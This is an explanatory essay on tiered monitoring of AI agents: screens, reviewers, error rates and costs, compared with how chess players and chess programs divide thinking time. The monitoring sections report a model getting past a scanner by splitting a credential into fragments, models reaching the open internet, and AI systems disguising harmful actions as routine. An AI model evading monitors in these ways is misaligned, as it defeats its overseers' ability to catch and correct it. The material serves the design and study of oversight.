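# Tiered monitoring of AI systems, and what chess players' use of thinking time says about it

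## What is tiered monitoring, and what problem does it solve?

Tiered monitoring checks an AI system in stages, each more expensive to run than the last. A cheap first stage, the screen, checks every request the system receives and everything it says or does. The screen passes some cases to a reviewer, which may be a stronger AI model or a person, and the reviewer checks only those cases. Passing a case to the reviewer is called escalating it. Engineers also call tiered monitoring a cascade, because each stage determines what the next one receives. A monitor is any model, program or person that does this kind of checking, so screens and reviewers are both monitors.

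Tiered monitoring is a response to the volume of work that AI systems now do. Much of that work falls to agents, which are language models with tools that let them run code, edit files or send messages. OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to models from dozens of developers, handled 209 billion requests in the year to November 2026, or about 6,600 a second (*State of AI 2026*, 2026). Accounts that behaved like agents sent requests a median of 8.5 seconds apart and used a tool in 80% of them. Their requests were long, averaging 86,200 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), because an agent typically resubmits its instructions, files and earlier results at each step. A person who wanted to approve every step would have to read the equivalent of a short novel every few seconds, much of it repeated from the step before, or keep the agent waiting.

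In practice, people are involved in a smaller share of an agent's actions when tasks are more complex. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers use Claude models, found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. One likely reason, according to Anthropic, is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

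The imbalance is even greater inside AI companies. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) combines several figures Anthropic has published about its internal agents. Automated monitors on the company's most-used internal platform flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. People read about 50 a week, which is roughly one for every 2,000 flagged and one for every one to two million produced.

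A strong AI model can take over much of the reading, but running it takes computing power. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* that their monitors added 23.7% to the computation needed to run a chat model, and those monitors looked for a single kind of harm, information about chemical weapons. Looking for a dozen kinds of harm, with a model capable enough to follow what an agent is doing, would take much more computation.

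### Rare harms and the two kinds of error

Almost all of this activity is harmless. The share of cases that are harmful is called the base rate. When it is very low, ordinary measures of a monitor's quality stop being useful. For example, if one action in ten thousand is harmful, a monitor that never flags anything is right 99.99% of the time.

More useful measures count the two kinds of error separately. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a monitor flags. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of harmful cases that it lets through. Recall is the share of harmful cases that it catches, so a recall of 95% means a miss rate of 5%.

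Developers can estimate the false positive rate from ordinary traffic, since nearly all of it is harmless. Recall is harder to measure because nobody has looked at the harmful cases the monitor missed. Developers usually make up harmful cases and count how many the monitor catches. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI did this in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* because real internal traffic held too few dangerous actions. Their monitor refused 90.3% of the invented cases in which an agent overstepped its task. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to test the whole chain, including human reviewers, by planting known flaws in agents' work and counting the share that nobody finds. US airport security already does something similar by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray feeds. As Pistillo and colleagues point out,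 such tests probably overstate how well monitors perform, since both people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test.

### A million actions

In an invented example, an AI system performs 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. A strong monitor has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and each check costs 2 cents. Checking every action costs $20,000 and catches 95 of the 100 harmful ones. It also produces 9,999 false alarms, which is 1% of the 999,900 harmless actions. Fewer than 1% of the monitor's 10,094 flags are for harmful actions.

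Even if a monitor wrongly flags only 1% of harmless actions, false alarms far outnumber real catches, because there are almost ten thousand harmless actions for every harmful one. If a person needs five minutes to review each flag (also an invented figure), reviewing them all takes 841 hours. A commentary in Tech Policy Press describes the same problem in security teams, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss the ones that matter.

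Now suppose a screen checks all million actions first and escalates 2% of them to the strong monitor. The screen has 90% recall and costs $100 in total. The strong monitor, now the reviewer, checks the 20,000 escalated actions for $400, bringing the total cost to $500. Of those 20,000 actions, 90 are harmful. If the two stages err independently, the reviewer catches 95% of the 90, or about 86. It also flags 1% of the 19,910 harmless actions it checks, or about 199.

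| | Strong monitor on everything | Screen, then strong monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Actions the strong monitor checks | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Cost of checking | $20,000 | $500 |
| Harmful actions caught, of 100 | 95 | about 86 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | about 199 |
| Share of final flags that are real | 0.9% | 30% |

So the cascade misses nine or ten harmful actions that full review would have caught, and it saves $19,500, or roughly $2,000 per missed action. That is worthwhile if the average missed action does less than about $2,000 of damage. The cascade is clearly better if the typical harm is a deleted test file, but if it is a stolen customer database, the strong monitor should check everything.

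The assumption of independence hardly affects how many harmful actions the cascade catches, but it greatly affects the number of false alarms. The screen misses 10 harmful actions, and the strong monitor on its own would miss 5. The cascade catches 90 if those 5 are all among the screen's 10, and 85 if none are. The harmless actions that a screen escalates tend to resemble harmful ones, so the strong monitor is likely to flag them too. In the worst case, all 9,999 of the strong monitor's false alarms are among the 19,910 harmless actions that the screen escalates. The company then saves money on checks but still has 841 hours of flags to read.

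The example also shows why designers tune a screen differently from a reviewer. More than 99% of what this screen escalates is harmless. That would be unacceptable in a final verdict, but it is acceptable in a first pass, where each false alarm costs one 2-cent check. A miss by the screen is more serious because no later stage receives the case. This cascade can catch at most 90 of the 100, however good the reviewer is.

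Real searches can have similar proportions. In 2026 Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training, for signs that a model had reached the open internet. A first-stage scan looked for simple traces such as public IP addresses and web addresses. It escalated 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four serious incidents that the company already knew about, and no others as serious. This was a test of recall, but a very small one, with only four known incidents. A transcript with no recognizable address in it would also not have passed the first stage.

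### Before the action or after it

A monitor can hold an action back until it passes the check, or it can read the record later. In the million-action example, a monitor that blocks actions prevents the ones it catches, while one that reads the record later only lets somebody find out about them after they have happened.

Blocking prevents the harm, but every check adds delay and every false positive stops legitimate work. The output monitor of Sharma and colleagues scores a chat model's answer token by token and can cut it off mid-sentence. Together with a companion monitor on users' requests, it raised the share of refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which would be 3,800 extra refusals per million requests. Tiering reduces the delay because only escalated actions have to wait. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 agent actions from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 ran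 at once inside a sandbox, a restricted environment in which the agent can do limited damage. The other 720 needed to reach outside it, so a separate model reviewed each of them first and refused seven.

Review after the fact slows nothing down, and the reviewer has time to read the whole transcript, including how things turned out. But *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the harmful actions may already have occurred by the time anyone looks. Pistillo and colleagues split the delay into three parts: from the action to the flag, from the flag to the review, and from the review to the remedy. They cite an incident at OpenAI in which the monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes after that, but the company didn't stop the run until two and a half hours later.

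How much delay is tolerable depends on how quickly the harm sets in. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating and monitoring AI systems, formally requires evidence for each item on a monitoring plan that detection is faster than the onset of the harm. A weekly review may be soon enough to catch an agent that slowly skews the results of a month-long research project, but it is too late for one that emails a password to a stranger.

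A monitor can also pause an agent, which is an option between blocking an action and reviewing it later. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that follows an agent's whole sequence of actions and can halt the session until the user has looked. OpenAI built it after a model got past a scanner by splitting a login credential into two fragments and rejoining them later. Each step could pass a check on its own, so a blocking monitor that judges actions one at a time is poorly suited to catching this. Deciding when to check therefore also involves deciding whether to check single actions or everything the agent has done so far.

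### Three reasons to escalate

"Escalate what looks risky" conflates three different reasons for a closer look: suspicion, uncertainty and stakes. Suppose an agent is tidying up a company's server. If it tries to copy a file of passwords to an unfamiliar address, the screen gives this a high score for harm, and the reason for a closer look is suspicion. If it runs a script in a format that the screen handles badly, the score lands in the middle of the range, which is weak evidence either way, and the reason is uncertainty. If it deletes an old database, as the user asked, the screen gives this a low score, probably rightly, but the company loses its records if the agent has picked the wrong database. The reason is then the stakes, meaning how much would be lost if the action turned out to be harmful.

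Suspicion is the reason for review that most people think of first. Suspicious actions need review mainly because harm is so rare that even these actions are mostly harmless, as in the million-action example. If a screen were reliably right about the actions it scores as harmful, a reviewer would add nothing, and the system could simply block them. Many permission systems do this for a short list of forbidden actions.

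A closer look is most likely to change the verdict when the first screen is uncertain. Escalating cases on this basis works only if the screen's estimates of its own uncertainty are reasonably accurate. There is some evidence from a related case, agents that stop to ask their users questions. Anthropic found that its coding agent did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The company interprets this as a sign of some calibration, but adds that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

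Escalating by stakes requires judging only what an action could do, not whether it looks bad. It may also be affordable. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of a sample of 998,481 tool calls were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a million actions would include about 8,000 irreversible ones, and the hypothetical strong monitor above could check them all for $160. The estimate is rough because Claude classified the calls and saw each one in isolation. The sandbox boundary that Trębacz and colleagues describe is a crude rule of the same kind, since it sends an action to review because of where the action reaches. *R-BED* has a more elaborate rule, which sorts possible harms into four tiers by their severity, the system's exposure to them, the state of the controls and the evidence, and how hard the harm is to detect. By default, the top tier gets a daily check of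 its warning signals and a weekly human review, while the bottom tier gets a monthly check and an annual review. *R-BED* lists as an untested hypothesis that this prevents more harm than other ways of dividing the effort.

Chess players have limited time on the clock and cannot examine every position in depth. On the usual account, experts play most of their moves by recognition, because the position resembles ones they know, and save calculation, the deliberate working through of moves and replies, for a few critical moments. An overseer of AI systems might similarly use a quick screen to clear routine actions and reserve careful review for the critical ones. This is a hypothesis, and it could be wrong. Strong players may not divide their time so neatly, or may gain little when they do. They learn which positions are critical from thousands of games with a clear result, whereas an overseer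 rarely learns what it missed. A misbehaving AI system may also make its worst action look routine, like a trap in chess, where a quick move by recognition loses the game.

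## How do strong chess players divide their thinking time?

Strong chess players think longer in positions where thinking is likely to help, and they do this somewhat better than weaker players. But they do it much less consistently than the usual account suggests, in which they recognize good moves quickly and calculate only occasionally. That account comes from experiments with small groups of players, beginning in the 1940s. Researchers can now check it against hundreds of millions of moves from online games, because the server records how long each move took and a chess program stronger than any human can evaluate the move.

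### What masters see and how far they look ahead

Adriaan de Groot's *Thought and Choice in Chess* (1978), first published in Dutch in 1946, reports the founding experiments on how chess players think. De Groot was a psychology student in Amsterdam and an international player. He showed players a position and asked them to choose a move as if they were in a tournament game, while saying aloud everything they were considering. The strongest players were grandmasters and the world champions Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe.

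De Groot looked for differences in how these players searched and found hardly any. Chase and Simon (1973), quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki, summarize his result by saying that masters consider about as many possibilities as weaker players, perhaps fewer, and look about as far ahead. They differ in which moves they consider, and weaker players spend much of their time working out the consequences of bad ones.

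After looking at a position from a real game for a few seconds, masters could also put most of the pieces back in place, while weaker players could not. Masters did no better than anyone else when the same pieces stood on random squares, so their memory was not better in general. Chase and Simon concluded that masters see familiar groups of pieces, or "chunks". Short-term memory holds only about five chunks, so a master who remembers 20 or more pieces must be remembering them in groups of four or five. If a familiar group also brings to mind the moves that usually go with it, a master can think of a good move before calculating anything.

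Later studies found that strong players do search more. Neil Charness's 1981 think-aloud data suggest that players look about half a ply further ahead (a ply is one move by one player) for every 200 points of Elo rating. Elo is the standard measure of playing strength. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should win about 64% of the time, and grandmasters usually have 2,500 or more. A difference that small in search depth would be easy to miss in a small experiment like de Groot's. Campitelli and Gobet (2004) gave players more complex positions and found that the stronger ones looked further ahead, searched faster and examined more positions. Connors, Burns and Campitelli repeated de Groot's experiment with 22 players about 70 years after the original, in *Expertise in complex decision making*. Grandmasters and international masters searched faster than the others, but overall the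 results supported de Groot.

This makes thinking time harder to interpret. A master who moves after ten seconds may have recognized the move or calculated several lines in that time.

### The first move that comes to mind

If strong players choose moves mainly by recognition, the first move they think of should usually be good. Gary Klein and colleagues tested this in 1995 and found that the first moves experienced players thought of were much better than a random choice from the legal moves. That is an easy standard to meet, because most legal moves in a typical position are poor. Beating the player's later ideas, or matching the move the player would choose after several minutes, is harder.

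Medvegy, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, gave this harder test to 34 players, most of them from a European university championship. For each of four positions, players had 15 seconds to write down a move, another 45 seconds to list other candidates, and then four minutes to calculate and make a final choice. Two grandmasters graded the moves on a five-point scale with help from a chess engine (a program that analyzes positions). On average, players' first ideas were better than their second, and their second were better than their third. Players rated below 2,400 chose better moves with the extra time, but the ten masters, all rated 2,400 or above, did not.

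This is some evidence for trusting a master's intuition, but it comes from ten people and four positions, so masters could have gained a fair amount from thinking without the experiment detecting it.

Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, repeated the experiment with 92 experienced but mostly weaker players. First ideas again had slightly higher grades than later ones, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Players ended up choosing their first idea only 37.3% of the time. The better players in this group listed more options than the others, although the theory behind both experiments predicts that better players will generate fewer because their first is good enough.

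Raab and colleagues conclude that relying on the first idea works well only at higher levels of skill. They also write that intuitive choices were no worse than deliberate ones, but the mean expert grade was worse for moves made under time pressure (2.32) than for moves made without it (2.93).

### Do players think longer where it pays?

These experiments gave everyone the same amount of time, but in a real game players decide how much of their clock to spend on each move. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, studied those decisions in 12.49 million games from Lichess, a free chess server. They analyzed 519 million moves, leaving out the openings, which players often know by heart, and the late stages of very long games.

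The study estimated the benefit of further thought in each position by running the chess engine Stockfish at two depths. A depth-1 search, which judges only the position right after each possible move, stood in for a player's first impression. A depth-15 search, which looks much further ahead and plays above grandmaster level, was treated as correct. The benefit is the difference in the probability of winning between the moves the two searches choose, as judged by the deeper search. It is zero when both choose the same move.

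In one of the paper's examples, the depth-1 search chooses to capture a pawn with Black's queen. The deeper search finds that this takes the queen away from Black's king, and that White can then sacrifice a rook and force checkmate. Black should offer to exchange queens instead. A player who took the pawn on first impression would lose, but a minute's thought could be enough to avoid the mistake.

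Players thought longer where the benefit was larger, under all 11 of the time limits in the data. In ten-minute games, they spent an average of 6.7 seconds more on a move when the benefit rose from zero to 0.4, meaning that the better move raised the probability of winning by 40 percentage points. In one-minute games, the increase was 0.67 seconds. An ordinary move in a ten-minute game took roughly 12 seconds, so players spent only about 50% more time when the benefit was 0.4.

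Thinking time and benefit were more closely linked in stronger players, although Russek and colleagues describe the increase as modest. Within a single player's game, the rank correlation between the two was mostly between 0.1 and 0.2. It would be 1 if the player always spent more time on positions with a larger benefit, and 0 if there were no relationship. Correlations this low leave nearly all of the variation in thinking time unexplained. This is partly because the measure relies on a depth-1 search, which does not always overlook what a person would. Even so, players do not seem to reliably pick out the critical positions.

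One reason is that players can't know in advance what thinking will reveal. Russek and colleagues calculated a second measure, the expected benefit, which treats the first impression of each move as uncertain and averages over the ways that deeper thought might change it. The expected benefit is high when several moves look about equally good and any of them might turn out to be much better or worse than it looks. It predicted thinking times better than the actual benefit did. Players also took longer over positions with a high expected benefit even when their first impression was right and thinking changed nothing. The measure somewhat overstates what players know, because it takes the size of the uncertainty from the deep search, which no player has seen.

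*Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (Barthelemy, 2025) looks at uncertainty more directly. Chess960 is a variant that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start, but the data on thinking time come from 1,000 blitz games on Lichess, with about 3,300 moves by players rated 2,000 or higher. Barthelemy used an engine to evaluate the best and second-best moves in each position, measured in pawns, where an advantage of 1.00 is worth about one extra pawn. Players moved quickly when the best move was far ahead of the second-best. They took longest when the gap was around 0.10 pawns, and were somewhat faster when it was smaller still.

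Barthelemy attributes the faster moves at the smallest gaps to memorized openings, where many moves are about equally good and players already know which one they want. Another possible explanation is that players gain little from thinking about two almost equally good moves, because the choice hardly matters. Thinking helps most when the options are hard to tell apart and the choice still matters. The peak is broad and the sample is small, so the figure of 0.10 is a rough guide.

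### The clock matters more than the position

Professional tournament games give players far more time. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022), in *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, analyzed 80,359 moves from 1,592 games between players rated at least 2,500, with two hours or more per player, leaving out each player's first 15 moves. The average move took 2.7 minutes, with a standard deviation of 4.2 minutes, and the longest took almost 64. A standard deviation larger than the average means that players spread their time very unevenly, making many moves quickly and thinking for very long on a few. This is the best support in the data for the idea that professionals concentrate their effort.

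Sunde and colleagues then estimated how three things affected the time spent on a move. They compared moves within the same player's game and adjusted for the move number and for which side was ahead. They measured complexity by the number of positions that Stockfish had to examine to search 24 plies deep.

| Change | Estimated effect on time spent |
|---|---|
| 30 more minutes left on the clock | 2.8 minutes longer |
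| Second-best move worse by one pawn, instead of equal to the best | 34 seconds shorter |
| 10 million more positions for the engine to examine | 12 seconds longer |

Both measures of difficulty have the expected effect, but the clock has a much larger one. Professionals seem to decide how long to think largely by how much time they have left. They also think slightly longer after a slow move by the opponent, by about 8 seconds for each extra minute the opponent spent, perhaps because a long think suggests that the position is difficult.

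It makes sense for players to use less time when less remains, since a minute matters more to a player who has only five left. Russek and colleagues measured this in the online games by comparing how often players won from similar positions with different amounts of time left. As the clock ran down, using the same amount of time reduced a player's chance of winning much more. A player who accounted for this correctly would keep speeding up. The online players adjusted less than that, and were slowest in the middle of their time allowance rather than at the start. Memorized openings may partly explain this.

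### Why faster moves are better on average

Sunde and colleagues found that, surprisingly, professionals' faster moves were better. The players found the engine's best move 56.5% of the time, and each additional minute of thought was associated with a 2.3-percentage-point lower chance of finding it.

Players choose to think longer in hard positions, so their slow moves can be worse on average than their fast ones even when thinking helps. Suppose a player finds the best move in easy positions 80% of the time after half a minute. In hard positions, she finds it 30% of the time after half a minute and 50% of the time after five minutes. If she moves quickly in the easy positions and takes five minutes in the hard ones, she finds the best move in 80% of her fast moves and only 50% of her slow ones, even though the extra time improved her play in the hard positions.

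Sunde and colleagues explain their result similarly, using a drift-diffusion model, in which a person collects noisy evidence about the options and stops when it favors one of them strongly enough. If one move is clearly best, the evidence builds up fast and the player stops early with a good choice. If the moves are hard to compare, the player thinks for longer and may still be in doubt when choosing. Even when positions are equally hard, a player who happens to spot the key idea early will stop early. More thinking adds information, but these selection effects outweigh that benefit in an average over many moves.

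If this explanation is right, the apparent harm from thinking should shrink in comparisons between equally difficult positions. It falls from 2.3 to 1.6 percentage points per minute once Sunde and colleagues adjust for complexity, the gap between the two best moves, and the time remaining. It doesn't disappear, probably because an engine's measures capture only part of what makes a position hard for a person. For example, the gap between the best and second-best moves is just as large when the only good move is an obvious recapture as when it is a deeply hidden sacrifice.

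A better test compares players in exactly the same position. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, found two middlegame positions that had each come up more than 12,000 times on Lichess. In one, the move that looked best at first was the best one. In the other, deeper search raised the probability of winning by about 15 percentage points. Players in slower games thought longer in both positions, but the increase was much larger in the second.

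More time led to better moves only in the position where there was a good move to find. The improvement leveled off after a while, which suggests that players needed only a certain amount of time to find it. Weaker players gained the most, but stronger players, who already chose well in the fastest games, also improved.

Two positions are a very small sample, and people who choose slow games may differ from those who choose fast ones. But the results were similar when Kuperwajs and colleagues compared players by the time left on their clocks. So there is no sign that thinking longer makes players' moves worse when they face the same position.

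### Do experts play mostly by intuition?

The case for intuition relies heavily on fast chess. Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, studied blitz tournaments, in which each player has five minutes for the whole game and little time to search. Blitz results were a good guide to normal playing strength, accounting for up to 81% of the variance in players' ratings. This suggests that slow calculation is not the main thing separating strong players from weak ones.

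Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, made a similar argument from exhibitions in which the world champion Garry Kasparov played about half a dozen grandmasters at once. He had much less time per move than in a tournament, yet his results were only slightly below his usual standard. Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, questioned whether the drop was slight. It was about 100 rating points, enough by their estimate to move the world's best player down to about 60th place. In their own data, differences in rating predicted results less well as games got faster. They concluded that slow thinking is at least as important for strong players as for weak ones.

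Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst (2003) took a more direct approach, using a chess engine to find blunders by the same 23 grandmasters in slow and rapid games. The grandmasters made more and bigger blunders in the rapid games, whether a blunder meant a loss of at least 1.5 pawns or a much larger one. Jerad Moxley and colleagues (2012) gave experts and weaker players tactical problems and compared the move each player first preferred with their final choice. Both groups chose substantially better moves after thinking, on easy problems as well as hard ones.

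These findings are compatible with those of Burns. A high correlation between blitz results and ratings means that the same people tend to win at both speeds, but it would still be high if everyone's moves got much worse in blitz, as long as the better players stayed ahead. So recognition may explain much of why one player is better than another, even though each of them plays better with time to calculate. Strong players also calculate quickly, so they may still be calculating in blitz.

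Moxley's result is harder to reconcile with that of Medvegy and colleagues, whose masters gained nothing measurable from four more minutes. The choice of problems may partly explain the difference. Moxley's problems had clear best moves that a player could find by calculation, while two of Medvegy's four positions called for long-term plans, where calculation helps less. There were also only ten masters, so the difference could be due to chance.

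None of these studies counted how many moves an expert makes by intuition, and it is not clear that anyone could. Players probably mix intuition and calculation on most moves, recognizing a few candidate moves and then calculating a little to check them. An average of 2.7 minutes per move leaves plenty of time for that. There is reasonable support for the claim that experts often find a good move at once, but not for the stronger claim that they could skip the checking on most moves without playing worse.

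### How the division of time goes wrong

Players who think too long early in a game run short of time later. Many tournaments give each player extra time at move 40, so the moves just before that are often rushed. In the data of Sunde and colleagues, moves 30 to 39 took about 1.3 minutes less than other moves. Players were also 4.3 percentage points less likely to find the best move at this stage than on moves of similar difficulty that they had spent the same amount of time on. Time pressure therefore seems to worsen play in some way beyond leaving less time for each move, perhaps through stress. A long think can thus lead to a mistake several moves later, on a move that would have been easy with more time.

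A long think can also end in a bad move. At the 2026 Candidates Tournament, which selects the challenger for the world championship, Hikaru Nakamura spent just under 68 minutes on a move against Javokhir Sindarov that turned out to be a mistake. No player spent that long on any of the 80,359 moves in the professional data. The chess blogger NDpatzer points out in *Science of Chess* that the decision to think may still have been right, since it has to be judged by what Nakamura could know when he started.

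Strong players can also go wrong in comfortable positions. Zegners, Sunde and Strittmatter (2020), in *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality*, compared professionals' moves with those of an engine limited to roughly human strength. Departing from the engine's choices made players' results worse when they were ahead but better when they were behind. Players who were well ahead also moved faster. Zegners and colleagues do not show that this haste causes the errors, but hurrying would be a natural result of feeling that the hard part is over.

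More thinking does not always help when a position only seems safe. In 2006 the world champion Vladimir Kramnik, playing the program Deep Fritz, moved his queen and overlooked a checkmate on the program's next move. He said afterwards that he had felt well, thought he had the better position, and had calculated the line several moves earlier and rechecked it repeatedly. The variations he checked did not include the threat. A player can divide time sensibly between moves and still lose because he never considered the dangerous reply.

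### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman had mainly studied the errors of intuitive judgment, while Gary Klein had studied how experts such as firefighters use intuition successfully. In their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they agreed on two conditions for reliable intuition. The environment must be regular enough that the cues a person can see reliably indicate what will happen, and the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Confidence is not enough, because people can feel just as sure when neither condition holds. They gave long-term political forecasting as an example of a field where the first condition fails, so experience doesn't produce reliable intuition.

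Chess meets both conditions unusually well. The rules never change, similar arrangements of pieces recur, and a bad move often loses material within a few turns. Every game ends with a definite result, and a player can review it with an engine the same evening.

However, players get much better feedback on their moves than on their use of time. If a player moves too quickly and the opponent also misses the refutation, nothing reveals the mistake. If a player spends 20 minutes and then makes the move that first came to mind, it's hard to tell whether the extra thought was worthwhile. This may be one reason why stronger players choose much better moves than weaker ones but are only modestly better at deciding when to think.

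## Do chess programs also think selectively?

Chess programs are selective too, even though the fastest examine hundreds of millions of positions a second, so selective thinking is useful for more than making up for slow human brains. But in the 1970s, programs that examined every legal move overtook the early programs that imitated masters most closely by ignoring most moves. Selection returned when programmers found ways for programs to examine each move briefly before deciding how much further to search it.

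### Shannon's two strategies

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, described two strategies for computer chess in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), eight years before anyone reported a full working chess program. He called the simpler one Type A. A Type A program examines every legal move, every reply, and so on to a fixed depth. It scores the positions at that depth with a formula that mostly counts pieces, then works backward, assuming that each side will choose its best move.

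A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and three moves by each side give a billion. Even at a millionth of a second per position, a program that examined every one would need more than 16 minutes to choose a move. It would also play badly, because its search would stop after exactly three moves by each side, even halfway through an exchange of queens.

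A program using Shannon's Type B strategy follows forcing moves, such as checks and captures, until the position settles, and drops moves that do not look worth exploring. Shannon took the idea from human players. In one of de Groot's experiments, a master considered only 44 positions before choosing a move.

Shannon called the choice of which moves to examine a "preliminary screening" and warned that it must not drop moves that "merely look bad at first sight". A move that lets the opponent take a piece may be very strong if taking the piece loses the game. He also advised against copying people too closely. Computers are fast and accurate but poor at recognizing patterns, so he thought they should calculate more and select less than people do.

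### Why programmers gave up selection

Early programmers nevertheless had their programs ignore most moves. Alex Bernstein's program of the late 1950s considered seven moves in each position, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Type B Strategy*. A four-ply search then ends in 2,401 positions, compared with 810,000 if the program considers all 30 moves in each position.

The weakness of this method is that the short list has to include the right move nearly every time. If it does so 95% of the time, and the omissions are independent, the chance of no omissions in a 40-move game is only 13%. Many omissions do no harm, because another move is almost as good. But the program also has to choose which of the opponent's replies to consider, and leaving out a single reply can lose a piece.

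Larry Atkin, David Slate and, at first, Keith Gorlen wrote the most successful program of the period, Chess, at Northwestern University. It won the first three North American computer championships, from 1970 to 1972. Up to version 3.6, it used one crude scoring function both to choose which moves to explore and to judge the positions at the end of the search. If that function underrated a sacrifice, the program never searched far enough to show that the sacrifice worked.

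Slate and Atkin expected their luck to run out in a series of "ridiculous, humiliating blunders", as the Chessprogramming wiki's *Chess (Program)* quotes them. In 1973 they rewrote the program to examine every legal move, an approach called full-width search. The rewritten program, Chess 4.0, won that year's championship a few months later after little testing, and a later version won the 1977 world computer championship.

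Those titles are weak evidence about full-width search, since the rewrite changed nearly everything else too and the old version had also been winning. *Computer Chess and Search* (Marsland, 1991) cites the 1980 world championship, where Belle, a full-width program, convincingly beat Chaos, one of the few selective programs left, in a playoff. Cray Blitz's developers also gave up selection, because the time it saved was often not worth the risk, and their program won the world title in 1983. But Belle had special-purpose chess hardware and Cray Blitz ran on a supercomputer. The choice between full-width and selective search was closer with less computing power. Chess 4.0, for example, lost to Chaos in 1974.

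### Examining every move at lower cost

Full-width search also took less computation than Shannon had expected, thanks to alpha-beta pruning. Suppose a program has found that one move leaves White a pawn ahead against the best defense. It turns to a second move and finds that the first reply it examines wins a knight for Black. The second move is already worse than the first, so the program can ignore Black's other replies. Unlike a Type B program, it skips only replies that provably cannot change its choice.

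With 35 moves in each position, a six-ply search has about 1.8 billion final positions, but alpha-beta needs to examine only 85,749 of them if it always tries the best move first. No program can always do that, since finding the best move is the purpose of the search, but a shallow search gives a good first guess. Programs therefore search one ply deep, then two, then three, and each search first tries the best moves from the previous one. Early experimenters were surprised to find that the whole series often took less time than searching straight to the final depth.

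### Looking further when captures are pending

A fixed-depth search is unreliable when it stops in the middle of an exchange. If the last move searched is a queen taking a defended pawn, a count of the pieces shows a gain of one pawn. One ply later the opponent takes the queen, for a net loss of eight pawns' worth of material.

Quiescence search, which develops the first half of Shannon's Type B strategy, deals with this. When a program reaches its depth limit, it keeps examining captures, and sometimes checks, until the position is quiet, and only then applies the scoring formula. The extra depth is feasible because the program leaves out most other moves at this stage.

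Quiescence search goes deeper only when certain kinds of move are available, so it can miss other kinds of danger. Marsland notes that simple versions handle forks (attacks on two pieces at once) and threats of checkmate poorly. He also describes a position where a bishop attacks Black's queen and Black can only delay the loss by putting four pawns in the bishop's way. Each pawn uses up two plies, so an eight-ply search may end before the queen is captured. The program then gives up four pawns and still loses the queen, an error programmers call the horizon effect.

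### How late move reductions work

Late move reductions brought selection back into the main search. The technique had existed in various forms for years and became very popular in 2005, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Late Move Reductions*. In its classic form it has four steps:

1. The program sorts the legal moves by how promising they look, using quick clues such as whether similar moves worked elsewhere in the search.
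2. It searches the first three or four moves to full depth.
3. It searches most of the remaining moves less deeply.
4. If a shallow search gives a move a better score than the best one so far, the program searches that move again at full depth and uses the new score.

In an invented example, a player has 30 legal moves, and the best of the first four scores +0.4, a bit less than half a pawn. The program searches the other 26 two plies less deeply. Three of those 26 moves show what can happen.

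| Move | Shallow score | Full-depth score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9th: pawn advance | +0.6 | +0.2 | Searched again and rejected |
| 17th: rook move | +0.9 | +0.7 | Searched again and now the best |
| 23rd: bishop retreat | +0.1 | +1.5, if searched | Missed |

Suppose each extra ply triples the work, so that a shallow search takes one unit of work and a full one takes nine. Searching all 30 moves fully would take 270 units. The program uses 36 units on the first four moves, 26 on the shallow searches and 18 on the two repeats, or 80 in total. This saves 70% of the work, and the program still finds the rook move, which a Type B program with a list of seven would have dropped. It misses the bishop retreat, the best move, because the point of that move appears only in the last two plies.

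The program may still find the bishop retreat. It repeats its search at increasing depths, and once the full depth has grown by two plies, the shallow search is deep enough to show that the retreat is good. If time runs out first, the program plays the rook move.

Real programs apply the same rule throughout the search, so the savings multiply. Each extra ply can then multiply the work by less than two, compared with about six for alpha-beta alone with perfect move ordering.

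Many modern programs also vary the size of the reduction. An engine called Ethereal uses this formula for quiet moves, meaning those that are not captures or promotions:

reduction in plies = 0.78 + ln(depth) × ln(number of moves tried) / 2.47

At a depth of ten plies, this gives a reduction of 2.3 plies for the fifth move and 3.6 for the twentieth, before rounding. Programs usually exempt captures and checks or reduce them less, even when they look unpromising, because a mistake about a forcing move can be so serious. PK adds in *Null move and LMR*, a discussion on a forum for chess programmers, that repeat searches are fairly rare, which is why the method saves so much work.

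The main weakness is that several reductions can add up along one line of play. A programmer in another forum discussion, *LMR revisited*, complained that this tends to make an engine miss threats in side branches. If every move in an attack looks unpromising, the program shortens its search at each step and may detect the danger very late.

### AlphaZero and Stockfish

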